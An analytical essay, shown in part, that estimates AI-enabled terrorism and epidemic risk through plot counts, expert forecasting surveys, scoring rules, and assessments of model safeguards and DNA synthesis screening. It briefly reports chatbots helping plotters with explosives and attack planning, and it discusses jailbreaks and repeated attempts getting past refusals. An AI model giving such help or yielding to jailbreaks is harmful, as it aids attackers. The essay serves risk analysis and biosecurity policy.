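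The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, a research institute, has looked for such cases systematically. Its *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI* counts at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the start of 2025, and analyses twelve that chatbots supported. According to Deutscher Präventionstag (2026), a German crime-prevention congress, Tech Against Terrorism, which tracks extremists' use of technology, has a list of more than 30 public cases. That list is almost three times as long, presumably because the two organisations use different definitions and cover different places.

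Small Wars Journal (2025) collected plots from 2025 in which people used AI to learn about explosives and avoiding detection, to picture an attack in advance, and to get step-by-step advice on tactics. Much of this was available before chatbots, though it took more searching. Established groups use AI too. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* describes a study in which Antonia Jülich interviewed 27 former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group. They described using chatbots to plan attacks, maintain weapons and build more powerful explosives. Boko Haram was killing people long before chatbots existed, so AI is more likely to have made its attacks deadlier than to have caused them.

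Some specialists doubt that AI will change terrorism much. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* argues that terrorists prefer tools that are cheap, reliable and easy to adapt, and that many of the predicted threats remain hypothetical. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts an effect that is "cumulative rather than revolutionary". The recorded cases fit that view so far, but they are weak evidence about epidemics, because building a virus requires far more technical help than attacking people with a gun or a truck.

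### Why the counts are not rates

These cases don't establish a trend, because much of the apparent increase reflects what Anthropic looked for and decided to publish. Conventional weapons were a new category in its 2026 report, and the company knew of no other firm that had published evidence of possible biological weapons work on its own platform. A chart of such cases would therefore jump from almost nothing to eleven in a single year. The cases are also not a representative sample, since Anthropic chose them because they were notable and new.

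A case reaches the public only if the person uses AI, the provider can see the conversation, someone recognises the danger, and someone makes the case public. Suppose half of would-be attackers use AI, 60% of those use a service whose provider can read their chats, the provider recognises half of these, and a third of the recognised cases become public. The public would then learn of 5% of would-be attackers. If the share who use AI doubled because chatbots had become as common as search engines, the number of public cases would double even if the number of would-be attackers stayed the same.

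Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computer, where providers cannot see how it is used. The developer of the Chinese air-defence software was already running a second model on an internal network alongside Claude. Even cases that a provider recognises may stay private. McQue (2026), in *How ChatGPT helped Canadian school shooter plan an attack and avoid detection*, reports that, according to court filings, OpenAI did not alert the authorities about the Tumbler Ridge shooter despite internal warnings. If the shooter had given up, the public might never have heard of the case.

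How hard AI companies look for plots will also change. An opinion piece in Breaking Defense (2026) urges them to treat conventional attacks as seriously as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones, and to hire terrorism experts. If they do, they will probably find more plots even if the number of plotters stays the same.

Counts can also be too high, because curiosity, fiction and legitimate research can all look like intent. Righetti's rates imply about 1.2 serious attempts a year among 100 million adults. Suppose a provider with that many users had a detector that caught nearly every plotter and wrongly flagged one in 100,000 other users each year. The detector would flag about 1,000 innocent people a year, and about one flagged user in 800 would be a real plotter. Investigators can rule out many false alarms, but not always with confidence. When Anthropic searched 30 days of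 activity associated with adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, so multiplying 35 by 12 would not give a yearly number of weapons projects.

Statisticians can estimate how many cases everyone has missed by comparing two independent lists. If police knew of 12 plots and AI companies knew of 10, with 4 on both lists, the companies would have found a third of the plots known to police. If they also found a third of all plots, the total would be 30. The method works only if appearing on one list doesn't make a plot more likely to appear on the other. Companies pass cases to the police, so the overlap would be too large and the estimated total too low. Even so, a rough estimate would be more useful than another separate count.

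### How long a doubling would take to show

Even with perfect records, small numbers take time to interpret. Multiplying the size of each group in Righetti's model by its rate of intent gives the expected number of serious attempts each year, for PhDs, science graduates and everyone else in turn:

Without AI: 0.045 + 0.6 + 2.0 ≈ 2.6

With AI: 0.045 + 1.2 + 4.0 ≈ 5.2

These totals assume that people who would fail try as often as people who could succeed, so nearly all the attempts would fail. Without AI, about one in 300 attempts would come from someone able to do both the laboratory work and the rest of the operation. With AI, about one in 76 would.

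Suppose that attempts happen independently at a steady average rate, and that someone starts with no preference between 2.6 and 5.2 a year. After *k* attempts in *t* years, the odds in favour of the higher rate are

2ᵏ × e^(−2.6t)

Each known attempt doubles the odds that the true rate is 5.2 a year rather than 2.6, because it is twice as likely at the higher rate. Each year also divides the odds by e²·⁶, or about 13.5, because the higher rate predicts 2.6 more attempts a year. If the true rate is 5.2, a typical year multiplies the odds by 2⁵·² ÷ 13.5, or about 2.7, so even odds become 20 to one in about three years. If only one attempt in ten comes to light, the rates to compare are 0.26 and 0.52 a year, and reaching 20 to one takes about 30 years.

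| Attempts that come to light | Years to reach 20 to one if the true rate is 5.2 | Years if the true rate is 2.6 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3 | 4 |
| One in ten | 30 | 38 |

These times are based on the average rate of attempts, and a run of years with unusually many or few attempts could change them considerably. They are still much shorter than the 247 years without an epidemic that it would take to distinguish an annual epidemic risk of 0.3% from one of 1.5%, so attempts are more useful to track than epidemics.

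The calculation for one in ten is optimistic because it assumes we know what share of attempts becomes public. If AI companies improved their monitoring and that share rose to two in ten, the public record would look the same as if attempts had doubled. Waiting longer would not show which had happened without other evidence about how many cases go unseen.

The starting rate is uncertain too. At the appendix's rate of one per billion, the 220 million people in the model would make about 0.22 attempts a year. Confirming that this rate had doubled would take 35 years, even if every attempt were detected, and it would not show that AI was the cause. Righetti notes that jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than 15 in the 2010s, before today's chatbots existed.

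### Predictions about the first attack

Another way to make claims testable is to predict what an attack would look like. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee and colleagues, 2026), published by Harvard's Belfer Center, examines how mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments might contribute to a major cyber, biological or chemical attack. It ends with two hypothetical scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions about how the first such attack may occur.

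Predictions like these can make a single event much more informative. Suppose each of the nine has a 70% chance of holding if the account behind them is right, and a 50% chance if a sceptic is right. If all nine held and were independent, the attack would favour that account over the sceptic's by (0.7/0.5)⁹, or about 21 to one. In practice the evidence would probably be weaker, because one mistake can lead to several of the expected features, so the predictions are unlikely to be independent.

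Investigators would also need to find out what the AI contributed, which is still in dispute for the Tumbler Ridge shooting. The predictions concern how a first attack would happen, so they can't be tested until one does. Even nine correct predictions wouldn't show whether the risk in the year of the attack had been 0.3% or 1.5%.

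## Asking experts and forecasters

The estimates of 0.3% and 1.5% a year are opinions. Historical counts, risk models and trials each provide part of the answer, and someone still has to judge how the parts fit together. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) explains why biology relies on such judgements more than computer security does. Specialists in biological attacks have to reason about events that have never happened, without the decades of recorded incidents that cyberattack specialists can compare their estimates with.

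### The 2025 survey

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its 46 experts and 22 superforecasters between December 2024 and February 2025, TIME reported. The institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that the experts came from leading molecular biology laboratories, a synthetic biology consortium, biosecurity think tanks and workshops on AI and biosecurity. Most had a doctorate, and 59% had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory research. People who attend such workshops may worry more than other biologists, but the superforecasters, chosen for their record in geopolitical tournaments, gave similar answers. Righetti used some of the survey's answers in his risk model, so the two estimates are not independent.

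The 1.5% estimate was for one of 13 scenarios, the one in which AI matches the best of five teams on the virology test. For another, in which AI enables half of all non-experts to make live influenza virus, the median expert put the risk at 1.25%.

Oddly, the test scenario got a higher number (1.5%) than the influenza scenario (1.25%). The test consists of 322 multiple-choice questions, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*, and a good score would leave many obstacles to releasing a pathogen. Most of those obstacles would be gone if half of all non-experts could make influenza. Respondents may have reasoned that AI with a virologist's knowledge would also help trained biologists, or help with more dangerous viruses. The gap is also small enough to be noise. But the answers suggest that many respondents took a high test score to mean that amateurs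 would soon succeed in the laboratory.

Most respondents expected AI to reach the capabilities in the survey between 2030 and 2040, but OpenAI's o3 met the virology condition about two months after the survey closed. The Forecasting Research Institute thought AI had probably already reached another of the capabilities, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats. Most respondents therefore gave the 1.5% figure for a situation they thought was far off, although being wrong about AI progress doesn't make them wrong about epidemics.

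TIME combined the forecast and the test result in the headline "Today's AI Could Make Pandemics 5 Times More Likely, Experts Predict". That conclusion follows only if the experts would really have raised their estimate to 1.5% after learning that AI had passed the test.

### Predicting a laboratory trial

The institute's next survey included a question with a known answer. In August 2025 Active Site told the institute about its laboratory trial of novices, and the institute asked 77 people to predict the share of novices who would complete all three core tasks. Parry, Williams and colleagues report the median predictions in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Each ratio in the last column is one median divided by the other.

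| | Internet only | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Trial result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The predictions of the 30 biosecurity experts fell between those of the other two groups. Virologists' predictions were the least accurate, perhaps because they have forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. The ranking of the groups is uncertain, because none of the differences between them was statistically significant. When Parry and colleagues repeatedly resampled the answers, the order stayed the same in just over three-quarters of the samples.

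Virologists also look much better on the ratio, which is the quantity a risk model needs. Theirs is the closest of the three to the trial result, and it almost equals the 1.32 that Hong and colleagues estimated for the three core tasks after pooling all the data. Superforecasters were better at guessing how many novices would succeed, but they expected more from AI than it delivered. (A ratio of two medians may differ from the ratio that a typical virologist had in mind, so this is only suggestive.)

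The same 77 people also forecast the risk of an epidemic in 2028, and their median was again 0.3%. The middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. The 15 people who had predicted the trial best, ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts, had a median of 0.18%. The middle half of their answers still spanned a roughly 70-fold range, from 0.01% to 0.725%, so knowing who predicted the trial best does little to show whose epidemic forecast is right.

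Three months later, 65 of the 77 learned the trial's results and answered again. Their median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. By Parry and colleagues' own count, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 made no change and nine raised them, though they write that most forecasters revised down. The answers also moved closer together, which Parry and colleagues see as growing consensus. But respondents had seen one another's forecasts as well as the trial's results, and people can converge on a number without learning anything about the risk.

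Parry and colleagues then asked respondents to imagine that someone repeated the trial in 2026 with newer models. The median forecast of annual risk was 0.3% if 5% of novices succeeded with AI, 0.7% if 25% succeeded (against 5% with only the internet), and 1.3% if 50% succeeded. These medians lie almost on a straight line, with each additional ten percentage points of novice success adding 0.2 to 0.24 points of risk. Extending the line to a success rate of zero leaves a risk of about 0.2%. This suggests that forecasters attribute around two-thirds of the 0.3% to things that don't depend on novices, such as accidents, trained biologists and states. That would explain why a fivefold rise in novices' success only a little more than doubled the forecast.

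Respondents didn't expect results like these soon. After seeing the 2025 results, they predicted that 7% of the AI group would succeed in a 2026 trial and 11% in a 2030 trial. On the same line, 11% corresponds to an annual risk of slightly over 0.4%. The 2026 prediction may well be too low, because forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and newer models no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back.

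### Why the forecast stayed at 0.3%

The two surveys are hard to reconcile. The first panel put the risk at 1.5% if AI met a certain condition, and AI had met it by April 2025. The second panel answered at least four months later and still put the risk at 0.3%. Either the second panel disagreed with the first, or people don't update their forecasts the way they say they will.

The surveys had different respondents, but chance differences in who was recruited cannot explain a gap this wide, because at least three-quarters of the second panel answered 1% or less. The second panel may have drawn on more sceptical kinds of people. Superforecasters made up a larger share of it, although in the first survey their answers had resembled the experts'. The change in wording makes the gap slightly harder to explain, because the second survey also counted any human-caused outbreak that did $1 trillion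 in damage, which should have raised its forecasts.

Safeguards might account for more of the difference. In the first survey, the median forecast for the scenario in which half of non-experts can make influenza fell from 1.25% to 0.4% with safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic genetic material. A later forecaster who assumed such measures could reasonably arrive at 0.3%. But TIME's July 2025 article reported that the law did not yet require companies to screen orders, so the forecaster would need to be confident that this would change by 2028. The first panel might also have expected new safeguards when it gave 1.5%.

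The 1.5% may also reflect the wider AI progress that a pass would signal, and this effect alone could be large. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 5% chance that AI progress will be very fast, in which case she puts the annual risk of an epidemic at 2%, and a 95% chance that it will be ordinary, in which case she puts the risk at 0.2%. Her overall forecast is

0.05 × 2% + 0.95 × 0.2% = 0.29%

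She also thinks that AI has an 80% chance of passing the virology test early if progress is very fast, but only a 2% chance if it is ordinary. If she learns that AI has passed, the probability that progress is very fast rises to

(0.05 × 0.80) / (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.02) = 68%

and her forecast of an epidemic rises to

0.68 × 2% + 0.32 × 0.2% ≈ 1.4%

Her forecast rises almost fivefold, even though she thinks the virology skill itself adds no risk. If she later decides that progress is ordinary after all, she can return to 0.2% without contradicting herself.

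A change of mind like that probably doesn't explain the second panel's answer. AI had recently won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, far sooner than most forecasters expected, so the panel had little reason to conclude that progress was ordinary.

A more likely explanation is that the two panels agreed about the danger from capable novices but disagreed about what an AI's test score implies. The first panel gave 1.25% for a world in which half of non-experts can make influenza, and the second gave 1.3% for one in which half of novices complete the core tasks. These estimates are close, although the conditions differ. The first panel seems to have assumed that AI matching virologists on a test would soon lead to such a world. By the time of the second survey, models had matched the virologists, but nobody had reported amateurs making viruses.

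The second panel's answers are still somewhat inconsistent. Before seeing the results, the panel expected 27% of novices with AI to succeed and put the risk at 0.3%. When Parry and colleagues asked it to imagine a 25% success rate with AI in 2026, it put the risk at 0.7%. The hypothetical trial implied a larger benefit from AI because its success rate without AI was lower, but the difference in risk still looks too big. Some respondents may also have been repeating the first survey's 0.3%, which the press had reported shortly before the second survey began.

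The most direct check would be to ask the original respondents again, which TIME reported the institute planned to do. A survey could also better estimate a causal effect by asking for a forecast under a specific intervention. For example, respondents might imagine that AI advances exactly as expected, except that developers remove all knowledge of virology from their models. The difference between that forecast and the ordinary one would exclude whatever a test score indicates about AI progress in general.

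The institute's newest panel has a similar limitation. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 2% chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. By 2030, the figures were 0.08% and 1%. A catastrophe here means the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and it includes disasters that AI causes by itself. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. Almost everything about the world would differ between the two scenarios, so the fivefold difference in risk by 2100 can't show how much AI helps people do harm.

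### How the question is asked

People rarely have to distinguish a risk of one in 1,000 from one of one in 100,000, so their estimates can depend heavily on how they are asked. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the Forecasting Research Institute's research director, describes an extreme example from a survey of the public that the institute ran alongside its 2022 tournament. The public's median probability of human extinction by 2100 was 5%, between the superforecasters' 1% and the experts' 6%. The institute then showed the same people eight or ten events with known probabilities, such as death by lightning at about one in 300,000, and asked again. The median fell by a factor of 750,000, to one in 15 million.

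The second version also asked for an answer in the form "1 in X" instead of a percentage, so the examples may not explain all of the difference in answers. People asked for a percentage tend to choose a number from 1 to 99, and someone who thinks the risk is 1 in 15 million has to write 0.0000067%. The examples may also have made answers too low. When the institute removed the least likely examples from the list, several people chose the lowest number that remained. They may have meant only that extinction was as unlikely as anything they could think of.

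High numbers can also express an attitude. Karger recalls an interview in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about the risk of human extinction from AI and put the chance at about 15%. Few people would call 15% low after comparing it with the chance of dying in a car crash.

Reference examples can help people estimate small probabilities. During the interview, Karger asked Luisa Rodriguez for the chance that an American dies of a bee or wasp sting. Her first guess was below one in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, she revised it to one in 70,000, much closer to the actual figure of around one in 50,000. One success proves little, but researchers can use questions with known answers, like this one, to test which ways of asking work best. The institute was running such an experiment in 2024, under Pavel Atanasov. With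 forecasts collected from a few hundred people, some methods were producing more accurate answers than others, though Karger warned that this might not hold up.

Methods that improve estimates of the risk from lightning and bee stings may not work for epidemics. Lightning kills people every year, and last year's figures are a good guide to next year's. Karger suggests moving gradually to harder cases, such as the chance that lightning will kill a random person 50 years from now. Past records still help with that estimate, but technology might have changed the rate by then.

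As of the interview, the institute had not tried the reference examples on superforecasters or experts. Both groups are more used to small probabilities than the public, and many of their members already had views on these risks, so the examples should shift their answers much less. But even a small shift could matter, because the whole estimated effect of AI is a factor of five. If a change of format shifted experts' answers by 1/100,000 as much as it shifted the public's, that shift would still be larger than the estimated effect of AI.

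Some researchers hope that AI models can stand in for the experts. Some participants at the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) were uneasy about such a new and untested method, but there was also strong interest in finding out whether it works. It would be practical to ask simulated experts the same question in hundreds of formats. They would be less useful for estimating the level of risk, because a model trained on text that includes the 0.3% figure may just repeat it. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* also points out that human groups disagree so much that it is unclear what standard to judge the models by.

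### Which average to report

When forecasters' answers spread over several orders of magnitude, the choice of average can affect the estimated risk more than AI does. Suppose five forecasters give 0.005%, 0.05%, 0.3%, 1% and 10%. The median is 0.3%, the mean is 2.3%, and the geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of the answers, is 0.24%. The mean is almost ten times the geometric mean.

The mean is the right choice for someone who thinks each forecaster is equally likely to be correct and wants to calculate expected harm, but one extreme answer can easily distort it. If a single member of the 77-person panel had answered 50%, the mean would have risen by 0.65 percentage points, more than twice the median. The median is safer when respondents are likely to have made errors, and Righetti suspected that some in the first survey had misread questions about intent. But the median is the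 same whether the most worried quarter of the panel says 1% or 20%, so it can hide a serious warning from a minority. A survey should publish every individual answer so that readers can compare the mean and median. TIME attributed the 0.3% and the 1.5% to the "average" respondent, so readers could easily have taken them for means, although both are medians.

Medians can also give a false picture of change. Take three forecasters whose estimates with and without the new capability are as follows.

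| | Without | With | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 0.1% | 1.5% | 15 |
| Forecaster B | 0.3% | 0.3% | 1 |
| Forecaster C | 2% | 2% | 1 |
| Median | 0.3% | 1.5% | 1 |

In this example, the median forecast rises fivefold, from 0.3% to 1.5%, even though two of the three forecasters think the capability makes no difference. The real survey probably wasn't this lopsided. But the claim that the typical expert thinks AI multiplies the risk by five still requires the median of the experts' individual multiples, which can't be calculated from the published medians.

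### Scoring a forecast of a rare event

Forecasting tournaments reward accuracy, and their organisers often measure it with the Brier score. This is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the true probability is *p* and someone forecasts *q*, the expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

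Even a forecaster who knows the true probability p has an expected Brier score of p(1 − p), because nobody can foresee chance. A wrong forecast adds a penalty equal to the square of its distance from p. If the true risk of an epidemic is 0.3% and the forecast is 1.5%, the penalty is 0.012², or about 0.00014, on top of an unavoidable 0.003. The penalty for this fivefold error is the same as for the trivial error of giving a fair coin a 51.2% chance of landing heads.

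Luck can easily outweigh a penalty this small. In a year without an epidemic, the forecaster who said 0.3% scores better by 0.0002. In a year with one, the forecaster who said 1.5% scores better by 0.024, which cancels the other's advantage from 110 years without an epidemic. The better forecaster would need about 330 independent questions of this kind for their average lead to reach twice its standard error. The practical way to find people who are good at estimating small probabilities is a tournament that asks about hundreds of different rare events, though they might not also be good at forecasting epidemics.

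Another option is the logarithmic score, which is much more sensitive to ratios. A forecaster's penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability they gave to what actually happened. Saying 1.5% when the truth is 0.3% adds about 25 times as much to the expected penalty as saying 51.2% for the coin. A forecaster who says 0% and is wrong receives an infinite penalty, which discourages careless zeros. The stronger penalty might make forecasters take more care over small probabilities, but there would still be too few epidemics to score them on.

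### The Lugar survey

One old survey asked about similar events, and the period its forecasts covered has now ended. In late 2004 and early 2005, Richard Lugar, who chaired the US Senate's foreign relations committee, sent out 132 questionnaires asking for the probability of four kinds of attack. *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar, 2005) gives the answers of 85 specialists in weapons proliferation and national security.

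| Attack | Within 5 years, median | Within 5 years, mean | Within 10 years, median | Within 10 years, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosion | 10% | 16.4% | 20% | 29.2% |
| Major biological attack by terrorists | 10% | 19.7% | 20% | 32.6% |
| Major chemical attack by terrorists | 15% | 20.1% | 15% | 30.5% |
| Radiological "dirty bomb" affecting much of a city | 25% | 27.1% | 40% | 39.8% |

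For biological attacks, both medians come to a little over 2% a year. Only three of the 79 people who answered the ten-year question put the risk below 4%, or about 0.4% a year. The Forecasting Research Institute's median of 0.3% a year would have been near the bottom of Lugar's range. But Lugar asked about an attack with "numerous fatalities", which could mean far fewer than 100,000, so the lower median doesn't show that today's experts are more sceptical. He didn't define the phrase, so his respondents may have had different events in mind.

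None of the attacks had happened by the time of a later reanalysis, *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Booker, Baxter and Scouras, 2024), which calls the experts' predictive ability poor. In one calculation, it treats the mean five-year forecasts as rates of attack and finds a probability of around 50% that 15 years would pass without an attack of a given type, which it compares to flipping a coin. But an outcome with a 50% chance is unsurprising, and a forecaster who gave a biological attack a 20% chance within ten years also gave an 80% chance that none would happen. The absence of any single type of attack is therefore only weak evidence against the forecasts.

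The four types together are more informative. Adding up the mean forecasts gives an expected 0.83 attacks every five years, or 2.5 in 15 years. The chance of seeing none is e^(−2.5), or about 8%. A sceptic who put every rate at a tenth of the experts' would have given that outcome a 78% chance, so the record favours the sceptic by between nine and ten to one. Using the medians instead raises the chance of no attacks to 17% and lowers the odds for the sceptic to about five to one. Both calculations treat the four types as independent, but Lugar warned that they are not. If the same groups or security failures could lead to several kinds of attack, 15 years without an attack are weaker evidence for the sceptic.

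The answers also show signs of guesswork. The median for a chemical attack was 15% over both five and ten years, which would leave no additional risk in the second five years. Booker and colleagues found that 12% of all forecasts fell between 50% and 59%, compared with about 4% in the ranges on either side. They suspect that many people answered exactly 50%, which someone might write to mean "I don't know". But these answers explain little of the high averages. If everyone in the 50–59% range for the ten-year biological question answered 50%, leaving them out would lower the mean only from 32.6% to about 30%.

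The answers to Lugar's survey depended far more on the expert than on the question. Booker and colleagues estimated the individual answers from his charts and found that the type of attack and the length of the period accounted for only 8% of the variation. They couldn't explain the rest because the published report didn't link answers to individual experts or their reasons. The charts also put every answer above zero and below 10% in one group, so a forecast of 0.01% looks the same as one of 9%. Booker and colleagues recommend that future surveys record people's reasoning and ask for a range instead of a single number.

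Lugar said his survey was not a scientific poll, but most of the documents that later cited it took the results at face value. The years without an attack are evidence that the experts' rates were too high, but they don't show by how much, because they fit a rate a tenth as large almost as well as one a thousandth as large. It would therefore be a mistake to divide today's forecasts by ten on the basis of the survey's record. Lugar's respondents also answered within four years of the attacks of September 2001 and had no particular record as forecasters.

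## Allowing for safeguards and defences

Righetti's estimate of 1.0% a year leaves out new safeguards, while a forecast for 2028 allows for any filters on AI models and checks on DNA orders that the forecaster expects by then. A reader who confuses the two could be wrong by a factor of three.

### With and without safeguards

Much of the evidence about AI's abilities, including Active Site's trial, comes from tests with the safeguards switched off. In April 2026 SecureBio tested pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 without the usual filters, and the models beat every human expert's score on SecureBio's tests of biological knowledge. These results show what help people could get if they defeated the filters or had an equally good model without any. Readers who assume that every user can get the same help will overestimate the present danger.

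The opposite mistake is to treat a low estimate that assumes safeguards as proof that the capability is harmless. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median expert put the annual risk of an epidemic at 1.25% if AI let half of non-experts make influenza, and at 0.4% if safeguards were also in place. A government that dropped the safeguards because of the 0.4% estimate would, by the same expert's estimate, face a risk of 1.25%.

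It is also easy to count safeguards twice. Suppose a forecaster accepts both figures and thinks there is a 40% chance that the safeguards will exist by 2028. Her forecast for a world with that capability is

0.4 × 0.4% + 0.6 × 1.25% = 0.91%

If an official assumes that the 0.91% doesn't account for safeguards and applies the experts' proportional reduction, he will get 0.29%, which is lower than the 0.4% she expects even with every safeguard in place.

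### What the experts assumed

The 0.4% estimate assumes stronger measures than its usual description suggests. The institute's short summary mentions protection against jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions) and a law requiring DNA companies to screen customers and orders. The full scenario also required developers to keep the most advanced models proprietary, so nobody could download them, and applied the screening law across the major economies.

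Under those conditions, the safeguards remove 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that the capability adds to the 0.3% baseline. The remaining 0.1 points may understate how much risk AI still adds, because DNA screening would also stop some attackers who don't use AI. The baseline with screening should therefore be below 0.3%.

Whether such a large reduction is plausible depends on how many people each safeguard stops and whether the same people get past both. For example, protected models and DNA screening might each stop 80% of would-be attackers. If the two fail independently, 20% of the people who get past the first also get past the second, which leaves 4% of the original group. But if everyone who can defeat one can also defeat the other, the second safeguard stops nobody else and 20% remain.

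The truth is probably somewhere in between, because skill and patience help with both. For instance, a fifth of attackers might be skilled enough to have an 80% chance of getting past each safeguard, while the rest have a 5% chance. Each safeguard still stops 80% of attackers overall, but the share who get past both is

0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.05² = 13%

The table applies these shares to the 0.95 points that AI adds, and leaves the 0.3% baseline alone.

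| Each safeguard stops | Overlap between those who get past | Share past both | Annual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | None beyond chance | 4% | 0.34% |
| 80% | Partial, as in the example | 13% | 0.42% |
| 80% | Complete | 20% | 0.49% |
| 50% | None beyond chance | 25% | 0.54% |
| 50% | Complete | 50% | 0.78% |

The experts' 0.4% is therefore reasonable if each safeguard stops about 80% of the additional attackers, even if the safeguards overlap a good deal. If each stops only half, 0.4% is too low even if the safeguards are completely independent.

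### How well model safeguards hold

Most public evidence on model safeguards comes from developers. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes internal and external jailbreak testing, including checks that the model resists jailbreaks found in earlier rounds. Those checks show that OpenAI has dealt with known weaknesses, but they can't show how many unknown ones remain.

Outside companies also test safeguards. LatchBio, a biology software company, measures whether models refuse disguised dangerous tasks while still completing ordinary research. Its *Analyzing Grok 4.6 Safeguards* reports that the latest version of Grok 4.6 had the best combined score of any model the company had tested, well ahead of earlier versions. A combined score can rise because a model completes more ordinary work, but xAI, Grok's developer, also reported substantial gains in refusals over Grok 4.5 and 4.3. Safeguards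 can evidently improve quickly, so a measured refusal rate may be out of date within months, whether too low or too high.

Even an accurate refusal rate can differ from the share of attackers stopped. If a model refused 95% of dangerous requests and each attempt were independent, someone who tried 20 times would have a 64% chance of getting at least one answer. Real attempts aren't independent, and repeated ones may attract attention. OpenAI says it has trained Astra to refuse more when a user has been flagged as potentially high risk. A project that takes months also needs far more than one answer. These considerations favour the defender, but they can't justify a specific figure, such as an 80% success rate for safeguards, without data on persistent users.

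Safeguards can also stop part of a project without stopping all of it. In Anthropic's case of the military institute, a safeguard blocked help with the grant application, but Claude still edited research documents afterwards.

Open-weight models are a bigger problem for the experts' scenario, because people can alter the copies they download and developers can't recall them. The best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones overall, though the gap may differ in biology. OpenAI's o3 matched the top virologists in April 2025, so even if open-weight models were 18 months behind, people could have downloaded one as good by October 2026. A rule that kept future models closed would come too late for that capability. It could still delay access to later capabilities, and the delay would be most valuable if governments used it to strengthen other defences.

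### DNA screening in 2026

Many laboratories buy DNA from companies that make it to order. Screening an order means checking whether the sequence is dangerous and whether the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), published by the US think tank Institute for Progress, calls synthetic DNA the best place to intervene, because almost every way of engineering a pandemic pathogen depends on it.

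Support for compulsory screening is unusually broad. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking Congress to require screening and record-keeping. Biologists, security officials and executives of DNA companies also signed the letter, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (FAI, 2026), which the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) helped to organise. The signatories call the evidence on AI's present threat to biosecurity "genuinely mixed" and say that the case for screening doesn't depend on it. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack, a signatory who heads a DNA company, asks for "a level playing field" because companies that screen bear costs that their competitors avoid.

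On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a new screening policy. Researchers with federal life-science funding will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, from approved suppliers. The suppliers must check customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. Under the previous rules suppliers largely vouched for themselves, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. The National Institute of Standards and Technology will now verify the screening systems. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding.

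This is still much weaker than the law in the experts' scenario. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that the policy doesn't apply to privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. It takes full effect only in October 2027, and a later administration could change it. Bills that would cover the whole market were still before Congress in November.

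Other countries have gaps too. As of RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* (2026), no law required screening across the European Economic Area, though the proposed EU Biotech Act would. China has about a third of the companies that make gene-length DNA, more than any other country. *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that many suppliers elsewhere, particularly in poorer countries, have no explicit duty to screen.

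American rules may have some influence abroad. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that foreign companies might adopt screening to keep access to the US market. IFP reports that at least one German supplier has already bought a better screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for US grants.

### What partial screening achieves

*Competitive Compliance* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, cites experts' estimate that 20% of synthetic DNA orders go unscreened. The estimate covers all orders, most of which come from ordinary researchers, and doesn't measure how carefully companies check them, so it doesn't show that screening stops 80% of attackers. IFP reports that current screening proved inadequate against a determined buyer in several unpublished tests.

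IFP worked with Rocco Casagrande, a biosecurity specialist, to model how the risk falls as more companies screen orders. In the model, an attacker may be deterred before ordering, may meet a company that screens, and may try again after a refusal. Screening barely reduces the risk until 50–60% of companies take part, after which the benefit grows rapidly. IFP's targets for 2030 are that more than 80% of companies screen and that 90% of companies correctly identify dangerous orders in realistic tests.

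A simplified calculation produces a similar curve. It assumes that an attacker picks companies at random, that screening catches 90% of dangerous orders, and that the attacker has a 50% chance of giving up or getting caught after each refusal. If *b* is the chance that an order is blocked, the chance of eventual success is (1 − b)/(1 − 0.5b).

| Companies that screen | Attackers who eventually succeed |
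|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 20% | 90% |
| 40% | 78% |
| 60% | 63% |
| 80% | 44% |
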